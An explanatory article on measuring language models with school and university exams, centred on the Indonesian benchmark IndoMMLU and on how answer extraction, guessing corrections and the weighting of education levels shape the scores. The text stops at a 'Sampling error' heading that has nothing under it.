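# School and university exams by education level as a measure of language-model proficiency

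## What it means to give a language model a school exam

An exam-based benchmark is a fixed set of real exam questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare what language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, know and can work out. Some of these benchmarks also record each question's education level, meaning the school stage it was written for, such as primary school, junior high, senior high or university entrance, so that researchers can report a separate score for each stage. In *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*, Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023) did this with an Indonesian benchmark called IndoMMLU and found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, passed only at the primary school level.

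That verdict no longer holds. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT earned 503 of 550 points on the University of Tokyo's science-track entrance exams, where the best human candidate earned 453, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). In November, Claude Opus 5.5 answered every English reading and mathematics question correctly on South Korea's new entrance exam, as Jung (2026) reported in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*. Scores like these create a ceiling effect, in which most test-takers score near the maximum and the exam can no longer tell them apart.

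### From question to score

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After training, it uses these predictions to continue whatever text a user supplies (the prompt), including an exam question.

In testing, an item is a question together with its options and answer key, and a distractor is a wrong option. One item from New York's eighth-grade science exam is about what happens to the particles in a block of iron as it melts. The correct option is that they move faster, and the distractors are that they gain mass, contain less energy or grow in volume.

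In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, multiple-choice questions in prompts that ended with the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and counted the most probable letter as its choice. The model does not have to show any working, and this method produces an answer even when the model has no useful knowledge of the subject. A multiple-choice result therefore means little until it is compared with the chance score, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options.

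Newer systems can do much more with an exam paper. In the Korean test, by Claude's own account, the formulas in the PDF came through garbled, so it converted the pages to images and worked from those. It also ran Python code for two probability questions to go through every possible combination. Jung notes that settings and tool use differed between the models in that test. "The model took the exam" can therefore describe quite different procedures, including some that a student in an exam hall couldn't use.

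A model's score also depends on whether the prompt includes solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has none, while a few-shot prompt puts a few before the question. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five examples.

Both of those figures are aggregate accuracies, meaning the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, whatever their level or subject. Aggregate accuracy is useful for rough comparison. GPT-3's 43.9% was well above chance and above the 34.5% that online workers without special training scored on the same test, but far below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Aggregate accuracy is nearly useless, though, for finding out where a model is weak. GPT-3 scored 69% in US foreign policy and 26%, about chance, in college chemistry.

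Averaging also hides differences between school stages. Suppose half of a test's questions come from primary school exams and half from university entrance exams. A model that scores 90% on the primary school half and 30% on the university entrance half has an overall accuracy of 60%, the same as a model that scores 60% on both. Adding more primary school questions would raise the first model's overall score even though the model itself had not improved.

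Koto and colleagues set the pass mark for IndoMMLU at 65%. GPT-3.5 failed overall, with 53.2%, but passed primary school science with 76.3%.

### Why researchers turned to exams

In the 2010s, AI researchers measured much of their reported progress with tests they had made themselves. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, called these tests "internal yardsticks" and valued exams because they come from outside the field. Teachers write exams to test students, rather than computers, on a stated curriculum. Koto and colleagues add that education science has decades of experience designing tests of comprehension and analysis as well as recall, and that AI researchers have drawn on it too little.

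Exams also cover many subjects, including physics, history, religion and the national language, and the questions and answer keys already exist. *M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) argued that human exams are better suited than other benchmarks to evaluating general intelligence, because one exam requires language understanding, subject knowledge and problem-solving together. It gathered questions from three stages of schooling to measure a model's proficiency at each. Exams also allow models to be compared with people. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used official admission and qualification exams partly because so many people sit them, about 12 million a year for China's Gaokao alone.

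People know, or feel they know, what passing an exam means. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, thought this was the only major advantage exams really had, and even then a mixed blessing. His doubt is reasonable because someone who hears that a program passed eighth-grade science will tend to assume it can do everything else a passing eighth-grader can, most of which the exam didn't test.

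Researchers were trying to build exam-taking programs before large language models existed. Japan's Todai project, which ended in 2016, produced several systems for parts of the University of Tokyo entrance exam, in some cases after researchers had modified or annotated the questions. The Aristo project, launched in 2014 by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, attempted New York State's Regents science exams for grades 4, 8 and 12, with every question exactly as written.

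The first Aristo system scored well below 50% even on multiple-choice questions for fourth-graders. One of its early methods joined each option to the question, searched a large text collection for a sentence that stated the combination, and picked the option with the best match. This works when somebody has written the answer down, but many exam questions describe a situation nobody has written about before.

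Other groups also found the task hard. More than 700 teams entered a public competition on eighth-grade science described in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016), and the top score rose from 32.5% to 58.8% in about four months. By 2019 Aristo had reached 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions it attempted. Clark and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a new generation of language models, which they had trained further on reading comprehension and science questions. New York State counts 65% as meeting its standards and scores above 85% as meeting them with distinction, but its scores include laboratory work as well as the written exam.

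MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, widened the range from one subject to 57, and other researchers soon adopted it as a standard measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. In the same report, OpenAI returned to whole exams, which drew more public attention. It used a simulated US bar exam, the SAT, and the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take for college credit. Many of these contain free-response questions, which test-takers answer in their own words or working instead of choosing from options. OpenAI combined the marks using each exam's published rules and converted the total into a percentile of human test-takers.

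GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On Advanced Placement exams, GPT-4 earned a 5, the highest grade, in biology but only a 2 in English literature, which placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentile, no better than GPT-3.5.

The report also addresses contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI scored each exam a second time without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

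### Reading results by school stage

OpenAI's list includes exams from high school biology to a sommelier's certificate, but they don't form a series of rising levels. Clark and Etzioni had wanted such a series, and counted "a graduated progression from simple tasks to those requiring deep understanding" among the merits of school exams. They reported that Aristo scored 75% in fourth grade, 63% in eighth and 41% in twelfth.

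A level profile gives a model's accuracy separately for each education level. With a pass mark of 65%, the 2016 version of Aristo passes at fourth grade, narrowly fails at eighth and falls far short at twelfth. The profile shows where the system begins to fail, which an overall percentage would not.

Reading a profile this way assumes that the levels are in order of difficulty for models, as they roughly are for pupils, and that the benchmark's questions represent the levels they are labelled with.

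The more interesting assumption is that the levels are ordered by difficulty, which for people seems too obvious to state. A curriculum builds on itself, and a twelfth-grader can generally do fourth-grade work. But an item's difficulty is how often a given group, whether students or models, gets it wrong, and Davis argued in 2014 that it would often differ between the two groups. Exam authors leave out what every pupil knows, for instance that a watermelon will not fit in a sandwich bag and that folding it does not help. They also include things a machine can do by rule. In one fourth-grade question, students were given noon temperatures of 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees on successive Wednesdays in March and had to predict the next. A program gets the mark by merely continuing the sequence, and would get no credit for recognising that weather does not behave this way, which would be much harder.

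Clark and Etzioni replied that the exams test common sense indirectly. To choose the best surface for a roller-skating race, a pupil has to know that skates need a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth, while the word associations in the question (sand with surface, grass with race) suggest the wrong options. This is a convincing account of what a child must know, but Aristo's later results are harder to reconcile with it. The system that reached 91.6% in eighth-grade science scored 6% on simple questions about how many objects a person was holding. That score is far below chance, but it exaggerates the weakness, because Clark and colleagues had not trained the system on such questions and it favoured an option that was rarely correct. Even so, a teacher would expect a pupil with a distinction to be able to count a football and a carton of milk.

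The early scores do not settle whether exams for higher grades are harder for models either. In 2016, Aristo's accuracy fell with each step up in school level. On the exams of 2017 to 2019, the later system averaged 92.8% in fourth grade and 93.3% in eighth. Only its twelfth-grade score was lower, at a little over 83% on a separate set of questions. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4 did better on a contest for older students than on one for younger students. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American mathematics contest for students up to twelfth grade, and 30 on the AMC 10, the version for students up to tenth grade. GPT-3.5 scored 30 on the AMC 12 and 36 on the AMC 10. These are single papers and luck may explain part of the gap, but the results are reason enough to check the order of difficulty before relying on it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item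 difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of answers, can rank the items without using their school levels.

How well a benchmark represents a school level depends on which exam questions it leaves out. Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which Clark and colleagues estimated made up about 45% of the fourth-grade exam, 25% of the eighth-grade exam and 40% of the twelfth-grade exam. Its well-known eighth-grade score therefore covers only about a quarter of the questions, and its scores for different grades cover different proportions of each exam.

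Later benchmarks also omitted parts of the exams. Zhong and colleagues removed every question that needed a human marker, to make scoring automatic and consistent. Koto and colleagues left out mathematics, essays and anything with an image. If reading graphs and building an argument are what make exams harder at higher levels, a benchmark without them will make those levels look easier than they are. The gap between a benchmark and the full exam can be large in the lower grades too. When Aristo scored 75% on the fourth-grade questions it attempted, Clark and Etzioni wrote that no system came even close to passing the full fourth-grade exam.

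## IndoMMLU, a test running from primary school to university entrance

IndoMMLU follows the Indonesian school system, which has six years of primary school, three of junior high and three of senior high, followed by university entrance exams. Primary pupils in every grade study Indonesian, civics, mathematics, art, sports and religion. From grade 4 they add science, social science, a foreign language and a local language or culture, and they keep these through junior high. A recent reform moved the start of science and social science to grade 3. In senior high, science and social science split into specialised subjects such as physics, history and economics.

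The local subject depends on the province. For example, pupils in West Java learn Sundanese, while pupils in West Sumatra study Minangkabau culture through lessons and exams in Indonesian.

### Collecting the questions

Koto and colleagues chose seven teachers from 70 applicants, all with at least a bachelor's degree in education, and briefed them in a one-hour workshop. Each teacher searched the web for public exam questions in particular subjects and school levels, and recorded each question's options, answer key, school level, grade and web address. They skipped exams without an answer key and questions with images. The researchers compared a random selection of each teacher's entries with the original web pages and found them accurate. They then ran a program to remove duplicates and any remaining questions without a key.

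This check could only catch copying errors. If a website had the wrong answer key, IndoMMLU has it too. The teachers probably had little time to judge the questions either, since each did the equivalent of five full days' work and the finished benchmark contains more than 2,000 questions per teacher. Each question's education level is in effect the level labelled on the exam it came from.

The test has 14,981 questions, of which 30% are from primary school, 24% from junior high, 32% from senior high and 14% from university entrance exams. Koto and colleagues divide them into 64 tasks, each covering one subject at one school level, such as junior high Balinese. *IndoMMLU*, the dataset page by Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, instead lists 14,906 questions and 63 tasks. The missing task may be university entrance physics, which the paper includes among its subjects although its table of counts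 shows no questions for it.

About a fifth of the questions test the Indonesian language. Another quarter cover nine local languages and cultures, from Javanese and Sundanese, which have tens of millions of speakers, to much smaller languages such as Lampungic and Makassarese. IndoMMLU was the first dataset released for language-technology research on the last two.

IndoMMLU leaves out mathematics because its questions contain mostly symbols and little language, and because other benchmarks already tested mathematical reasoning. It also excludes questions with tables or figures, to keep the collection simple. Foreign languages are missing as well, although pupils study one from grade 4.

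Some of the remaining items ask for a single fact. A tenth-grade civics question states that Chapter 5 of Indonesia's 1945 Constitution covers government ministries, and asks which of five articles contains the provisions on ministers. The answer is Article 17. A model trained on the constitution may need no reasoning to answer this, even though the question comes from senior high school.

IndoMMLU has no mathematics exams, but it still requires some calculation. In one chemistry question from a university entrance exam, 10 mL of oxalic acid is diluted to 100 mL, and 25 mL of the diluted acid exactly neutralises 20 mL of 0.2 M (moles per litre) sodium hydroxide. The student must find the acid's original concentration. The sodium hydroxide amounts to 4 millimoles, and each molecule of oxalic acid neutralises two of sodium hydroxide, so the 25 mL contained 2 millimoles of acid, a concentration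 of 0.08 M. Undoing the tenfold dilution gives 0.80 M, the correct option. The wrong options match likely mistakes. A student who forgets the dilution gets 0.08 M, and one who forgets that each acid molecule counts twice gets 1.60 M.

### The scores of 2023

Koto and colleagues tested 24 models. Before each question, they put a line in Indonesian that named the subject and school level and asked the model to choose the correct answer. They did not have access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, so the strongest model they tested was GPT-3.5. It was already a generation behind when the paper came out in December 2023, though the paper's title refers to "large language models" in general.

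GPT-3.5 scored highest of the 24 models, with 53.2%. mT0-xxl, an openly available multilingual model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came second with 42.5%. Fifteen models scored within about two points of the 24.4% expected from guessing on this test, where questions have between three and five options.

A model's size mattered less than the languages it was trained on. BLOOMZ, another multilingual model, scored 38.0% with 7 billion parameters, while Falcon scored only 32.1% with 40 billion. Koto and colleagues suspect that Falcon and Meta's LLaMA had no Indonesian in their training data. Results from Bactrian-X, a version of LLaMA trained further on instructions in 52 languages, including Indonesian, support this. At 13 billion parameters, it scored 30.3%, against 25.3% for the original LLaMA.

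Solved examples in the prompt raised the scores of Falcon and LLaMA but lowered those of mT0 and BLOOMZ, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

GPT-3.5's score of 53.2% appears from the published figures to be an average over 25 subjects with equal weight, so the 109 questions on Dayak Ngaju, a language of Borneo, count as much as the 3,213 on Indonesian. If every question counted equally, the score would be about 55%.

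### Did GPT-3.5 only pass primary school?

The table gives the accuracy that Koto and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in the nine general subjects, starting with its best primary school subject. Scores of 65% or more are in bold.

| Subject | Primary | Junior high | Senior high | University entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | **84.6** | **73.1** | 63.5 | 48.2 |
| Christian religion | **83.7** | **77.6** | 62.0 | – |
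| Islamic religion | **78.6** | 59.9 | **67.7** | – |
| Science | **76.3** | **67.8** | 52.8 | 43.7 |
| Indonesian language | **74.7** | 61.8 | 55.1 | 42.3 |
| Art | **73.9** | **71.2** | 58.7 | – |
| Sports | **66.7** | 44.7 | 62.0 | – |
| Hindu religion | **66.7** | 62.0 | 55.1 | – |
| Civics | 64.6 | **65.2** | **65.4** | – |

Indonesian is the best subject for finding a trend across grades because it has 150 to 295 questions for every grade and another 381 from university entrance exams. GPT-3.5 scored close to 90% in grade 1, below 75% from grade 3 onwards, and below the pass mark from grade 7, the first year of junior high. The two strongest open models, mT0-xxl and BLOOMZ, started lower, declined in the same way, and passed only grades 1 to 3.

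Question length is unlikely to explain the differences in mT0-xxl's and BLOOMZ's results between education levels, even though the average university entrance question, at 205 characters, is about twice as long as the average primary school question. Koto and colleagues compared question length with each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen option, and found almost no relationship. Confidence was a reasonable stand-in for difficulty because the models' average confidence in a task closely tracked their accuracy on it. The researchers did not run the same check on GPT-3.5.

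Several subjects don't follow the trend. GPT-3.5's civics score was nearly the same at all three school levels. Its scores in Islamic religion and sports fell at junior high and partly recovered at senior high, but sports has only about 50 questions per level, so each one is worth about two percentage points. Koto and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's scores in civics and religion did not decline steadily because these subjects need less analytical thinking. This is plausible for civics, given questions like the one about Article 17, but less so for religion, because the Christian and Hindu scores fell at each higher level, as the science scores did.

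Whether GPT-3.5 passed only primary school depends on how passing a level is defined. It passed eight of the nine general subjects at primary school, five of nine at junior high, two of nine at senior high and none of the three at university entrance. If passing a level requires passing every subject, GPT-3.5 also failed primary school, because it answered 64 of 99 civics questions correctly, one short of a pass. If passing most subjects is enough, it passed junior high as well. Its overall score on the general subjects at junior high was about 65.5%, almost exactly the pass mark.

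Indonesian schools set the minimum pass mark between 65 and 70, depending on the subject, and Koto and colleagues used 65. At 70, GPT-3.5 would pass six general subjects at primary school, three at junior high and none at senior high, which is closer to the paper's title. The title is a fair summary of this gradual decline, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model could do primary school work and nothing beyond it. It overstates the ability of the other 23 models, most of which could not pass even primary school exams.

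### The local languages

The title also leaves out the local subjects, in which GPT-3.5 failed every exam at every level. Its primary school scores ranged from 31.1% in Dayak Ngaju to 50.0% in Sundanese and Banjarese. Its highest score in any local subject was 52.2%, on a junior high Minangkabau culture exam with only 46 questions.

The nine local language subjects supply about 44% of IndoMMLU's primary school questions. GPT-3.5 answered about 62% of all the primary questions correctly, which is below the pass mark, but about 76% when these subjects are excluded. No child studies nine local languages, so it would be unfair to conclude from the lower score that GPT-3.5 failed primary school. It did about as well as a pupil who passes nearly every subject but fails the local language class, whichever province the school is in.

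An unfamiliar language explains only part of this. The Minangkabau exams are in Indonesian, which GPT-3.5 handled well enough to score 74.7% on primary school language exams, but it scored only 38.0% on Minangkabau culture at the same level. One culture question asks how two people are related, using the Minangkabau terms *anak pisang* and *induak bako*, the second of which means an aunt on the father's side. Neither term is common in Indonesian, and a model that has never encountered them cannot work out the answer from the rest of the sentence. Koto and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 lacked the cultural knowledge, and the gap of more than 36 points between the two subjects strongly supports that conclusion.

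GPT-3.5 did no better than mT0-xxl on the local subjects overall, although Koto and colleagues list it at 175 billion parameters, more than thirteen times as many as mT0-xxl. Across all these subjects, mT0-xxl scored 39.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 39.3%. mT0-xxl was about ten points better in Javanese and Sundanese, while GPT-3.5 did better in Dayak Ngaju, Banjarese and Minangkabau culture.

School level is a much weaker guide to scores in these subjects. GPT-3.5's Sundanese score fell from 50.0% at primary school to 37.9% at senior high, but its Balinese score rose from 32.2% to 36.1%, and its Makassarese score rose and then fell. Some of these exams have fewer than 50 questions, so much of this variation is probably noise. Also, a harder exam can lower a score only if the score was well above chance to begin with.

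GPT-3.5's average of 53.2% combines results from two separate weaknesses. The model did poorly on advanced schoolwork in a language it could read, and on elementary schoolwork about unfamiliar places and languages. A developer would have to address these differently, since adding Balinese text to the training data will do little to improve a model's chemistry answers.

### The case for school levels, and its limits

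Koto and colleagues use the Indonesian language results to support their case for education science. They argue that a score for each grade shows how advanced a model's Indonesian is and where it needs work. The grade-by-grade results support this reasonably well. "Passes up to grade 6" is more informative than GPT-3.5's overall Indonesian score of 62.2%, and a teacher would know roughly what it meant.

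IndoMMLU takes exams and their labels from education, but specialists in educational testing would also want to know how pupils did on each question, and the paper reports no pupils' results. Its 65% pass mark comes from school rules about children's marks on complete exams. Nobody has shown that 65% on a collection of multiple-choice questions from the web represents the same achievement.

The researchers are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that their results give no definitive answer about the relative abilities of language models, and warn against overinterpreting them. They note that GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the questions in training, and that Indonesian schools also assess pupils through essays, laboratory work and practical exams. They think essays would test comprehension and critical thinking more deeply, but methods for marking them at different school levels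 barely exist outside English. The point about practical exams applies especially to sports and art, where multiple-choice questions can only test what a pupil knows about the subject.

### Scores since 2023

Several models had passed 65% overall by the end of 2024. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives 69.25% for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-72B, 67.75% for OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and 67.50% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters, just passed with 65.09%. Even models with seven or eight billion parameters had caught up with GPT-3.5, including Qwen2.5-7B at 56.42% and Llama 3.1 8B at 53.92%.

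*Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct* describes a model adapted to Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese by the Indonesian technology company GoTo and the research programme AI Singapore. For that description, the two organisations tested eight models of similar size. Four of the eight also appear in Alibaba's tables, and their scores in the two sources differ by about one point at most. The nine-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI scored highest, at 62.6%.

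These are all overall scores, so a developer trying to improve a later model can't tell from them which of GPT-3.5's weaknesses remain. Qwen2.5-72B could have reached 69.25% by scoring 39.3% on the local-language questions, the same as GPT-3.5, and about 79% on the rest. It could also have reached that total by scoring 60% on the local-language questions and about 72% on the rest.

No IndoMMLU scores by education level seem to be public for any leading model of 2025 or 2026, so the evidence has to come from other tests. These strongly suggest that general school subjects are no longer very difficult for newer models. GPT-3.5 scored between 42% and 48% on Indonesian entrance exams. On GAOKAO-Bench, which uses questions from China's university entrance exam, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 90% and 100% in every category that *OmniEdu* (2026) reports. Good results in Chinese don't guarantee good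 results in Indonesian, but the gap between languages has also narrowed. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in twelve Southeast Asian languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in every language.

Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A*, a comparison from a company that ranks its own model first, gives Grok 4.3 91.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.5% on MMLU in Indonesian. These scores are weaker evidence, though they look more direct, because the test is translated from English. Koto and colleagues built IndoMMLU partly because translated tests contain nothing about Indonesia and plenty about American law and customs.

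Exams written in the language itself may be harder for models. GPT-5.1 scored 78.09% on ArabicMMLU, a school exam benchmark that Koto also led, according to *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026). Gaps in regional knowledge or faulty answer keys could explain the 22 points it lost. Today's best models might not score 95% on IndoMMLU, even if they would easily pass most of its general subjects.

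Models' knowledge of Indonesian culture has improved a great deal, at least when the questions are in Indonesian. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) tested models on questions that require connecting several facts about Indonesian customs. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline by more than 10%, while two seven-billion-parameter models adapted to the region got only about half the questions right. Looking up facts also helps. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) let a model search facts from 151 Indonesian social science journals, together with the Indonesian Wikipedia. The model reached 81.4% on IndoCulture, a test written by people in eleven provinces about their own customs, which was the best result on that test so far. GPT-3.5's score of 38.0% on Minangkabau culture now seems to reflect the limits of models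 at the time.

*MATH-IDN* (2026) tested open models on the same kind of mathematics problems in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese, and found that they did much worse in the languages with little training text, above all Buginese. In *DeepSEA*, Google's smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, also dropped to 68.8% in mathematics in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. Gemini 3 Flash had no such drop, so the best commercial models may have largely overcome the problem in the languages tested.

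Extra training by the Indonesian company GoTo and AI Singapore raised Llama 3 8B's score on Sundanese language tasks, such as translation and summarising, from about 30 to 47 out of 100, and its Javanese score from 42 to 56. Its IndoMMLU score rose by less than four points, from 51.9% to 55.6%, which suggests that a model can get much better at handling a language without learning much more of what schools teach. In June 2025, GoTo and the telecom operator Indosat launched a 70-billion-parameter model that works in Indonesian and five local languages, including Javanese and Balinese, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lampungic, Makassarese and Dayak Ngaju have had far less attention, and the 2023 scores may still be the only language-model results on their school exams.

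## How answers become a score for each education level

A model that picks Article 17 in the tenth-grade civics question about government ministers adds one correct answer to its senior high score. To count that answer, researchers have to ask the model the question, identify which of the five options it chose and decide how to combine the result with hundreds of others. Each step can change a score by several points, enough to turn a fail into a pass.

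### Finding out which option a model chose

The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and look for an answer letter in it. Koto and colleagues used a regular expression (a text search pattern) to find the first letter in each of GPT-3.5's replies, then compared it with the answer key.

A model can reply without naming a letter. *Evaluating LLaMA on MCQA* (Musil, 2024), a university lecture, uses a question about what will most likely happen if a high-pressure system stays over an area for a long time. The options are fog, rain, drought and tornado. The reply "dry weather" points to drought but gives the program no letter to match.

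Researchers differ in how they mark replies without one clear choice. Koto and colleagues assigned a random option when GPT-3.5 gave such a reply, while Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, counted these replies as wrong. If a tenth of a model's replies to five-option questions were unreadable, it would score about two percentage points higher under the first rule than under the second.

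*E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese school questions, also used regular expressions to find answers in models' replies. One version of EduChat, a model designed for education, scored 54.0% with no solved examples and 14.4% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. It is more likely that the examples changed the form of the model's replies, causing the regular expressions to miss many answers, than that they removed so much knowledge.

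A second method, used in the original MMLU tests, avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. It requires access to those probabilities, and Koto and colleagues used it only for the open models. To estimate GPT-3.5's confidence, they had it answer each question seven times and counted how often it chose each option.

The third method compares the probabilities of the full answers. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of 0.25. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a probability of about 0.13, although each of its tokens is more likely. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which would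 give the longer answer the higher score in this example. Koto and colleagues also used a normalised score.

They ran the second and third methods on all 23 open models. The table shows the overall accuracy of six of them, including XGLM, a multilingual model that scored at chance level.

| Model | Option letters (%) | Full answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mT0-xxl | 42.5 | 36.4 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 38.0 | 30.5 |
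| LLaMA 65B | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| Bactrian-X 13B | 30.3 | 27.8 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 24.5 | 27.6 |

Koto and colleagues concluded that comparing letters generally worked best, with XGLM as the notable exception, and used that method for their main results. Their full results show a more regular pattern, in which all eight models that scored above 30% with letters did 2.5 to 7.5 points worse with full answers, while all fifteen models near chance did one to four points better.

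One explanation is that a model choosing a letter must both recognise the right answer and connect it with its letter, and the weaker models may have lacked the second ability. But their gains are small and could also come from something superficial, such as correct options being worded more naturally than wrong ones.

The choice of method can also change how models compare. When Koto and colleagues compared letters, the 3.7-billion-parameter version of mT0 was nearly level with BLOOMZ 7B, at 38.2% to 38.0%, but it led by 34.2% to 30.5% when they compared full answers.

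Some models also favour a particular answer letter regardless of the question. Hou and colleagues reordered the options so that each letter was correct for between 23.8% and 26.1% of the questions. A model that always answers B would therefore score about the same as one that guesses at random.

### Telling the model the school level

Naming the school level in IndoMMLU's prompt could in principle distort the scores for each level, because a model prompted with "primary school" might imitate a young pupil's mistakes.

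Sarapat and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea. They collected 1,568 multiple-choice questions from New York State school exams and British-style A-levels, with 392 at each of four levels from elementary school to A-level. They assigned three small open models, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 families, one of six roles ranging from kindergarten student to university teacher. The models received each question and its options but not its level.

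Assigning a role alone hardly changed the scores. Averaged over the six roles, Gemma scored 88.4% (89.0% without a role), Qwen 91.5% (91.6%), and OLMo 85.3% (85.9%). On questions above the level of their assigned role, the three models still answered between 81% and 90% correctly. Qwen, for example, solved an Algebra II problem by substitution while playing a kindergarten student.

Stricter instructions had more effect on Gemma and Qwen. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond their role, accuracy on questions above the role fell from 84.4% to 37.2% for Gemma and from 89.8% to 43.4% for Qwen. Gemma's accuracy on questions within its role also fell, from 91.2% to 78.8%. OLMo's accuracy barely changed. When the researchers began OLMo's reply with a reminder of its role, its accuracy on questions above the role dropped to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions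 within the role also fell, from 88.1% to 51.1%.

These results make it unlikely that briefly mentioning the school level changed IndoMMLU's scores much. The evidence is indirect, because the models in the 2026 study are much newer than GPT-3.5 and naming a question's level is different from giving the model a role. The study is more directly relevant to using a model to simulate a fourth-grader. A childish style isn't evidence that the model is working at a child's level, and a low score under strict instructions may show only that the model followed them.

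### Accuracy and guessing

Once each answer is marked right or wrong, the score for a level is a simple fraction:

accuracy at a level = correct answers at that level ÷ questions at that level

This fraction includes lucky guesses. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with m options per question. The expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

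k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

GPT-3.5 scored 42.3% on Indonesian language questions from university entrance exams. If these had five options each, its score corrected for guessing is (0.423 − 0.20)/0.80, or 27.9%. It scored 74.7% on primary school questions, which had four options each, and this corrects to (0.747 − 0.25)/0.75, or 66.3%. The correction widens the gap between the two levels from about 32 points to about 38.

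Indonesia's university entrance exam used to include a similar correction in its marking. Before 2018, candidates received four points for a correct answer, none for a blank and minus one for a wrong answer, according to the State University of Surabaya's page *Jangan Salah, Ini Sistem Penilaian Baru SBMPTN 2018*. With five options, a blind guess earns four points one time in five and loses one point the other four times, so on average it earns nothing. Under those rules, a candidate who answered every question and got 42.3% right would have received 27.9% of the available points, the same as the corrected score above. The 2018 exam dropped the penalty and weighted questions by how difficult they had proved.

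The assumption of four options at primary school and five at university entrance is approximate. Koto and colleagues don't give the number of options at each level, but their chance scores give some indication. Chance was 21.9% in the science subjects, many of which begin only in senior high, so some of those questions must have five options. Chance was 26.6% in the local languages, where most of the questions come from primary school, so some of those must have three.

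If some of the primary Indonesian questions also have three options, 66.3% is too high. If the chance score were 28%, for example, the corrected figure would be 64.9%. The dataset's loading code (to which garrethlee proposed a small change in *Add subsets based on level*) gives each question's school level and list of options. The exact figure can therefore be calculated by replacing 1/m in the formula with the average chance score for the level.

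Hou and colleagues gave every question in E-EVAL four options. They discarded questions with fewer and removed a wrong option from questions with more. This makes the levels easier to compare, but it also makes some questions slightly easier than the originals.

The correction also assumes that test-takers either know an answer or guess blindly, which is rarely true of pupils or models. Someone who can rule out two of four options on every question, but never knows which of the other two is right, will score about 50%. The formula turns this into 33.3%, as if that person knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. The formula works best for comparing tests with different numbers of options, and its results shouldn't be read as the share of answers a model knows.

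Corrected scores are also not comparable with the 65% pass mark, since schools apply that mark to pupils' uncorrected scores. A raw score of 65% corresponds to a corrected score of 47.5% with three answer options, 53.3% with four and 56.3% with five. The same pass mark is therefore somewhat harder to reach in exams with more options.

### The mix of questions

A model's overall score can change with the mix of education levels in the test. GPT-3.5's Indonesian language scores, for example, fell from 74.7% at primary school to 42.3% at university entrance. The table shows how much its overall score changes when the scores for the four levels are combined in different proportions.

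| Mix of questions | Primary | Junior high | Senior high | University entrance | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.5 |
| All of IndoMMLU | 30% | 24% | 32% | 14% | 60.8 |
| IndoMMLU's Indonesian questions | 35% | 26% | 27% | 12% | 62.2 |
| Mostly primary school | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 65.3 |

With the last mix, GPT-3.5 passes Indonesian, although its answers are the same. None of these mixes is correct. Even equal shares, which may look neutral, give university entrance exams as much weight as six years of primary school. Separate scores for each level avoid this problem, and readers can combine them in whatever proportions suit their purpose.

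Subjects need weights too, even within a level. GPT-3.5 narrowly passes the general subjects at junior high when every question counts equally, but it scores 64.8% and fails when every subject counts equally.

### Sampling error

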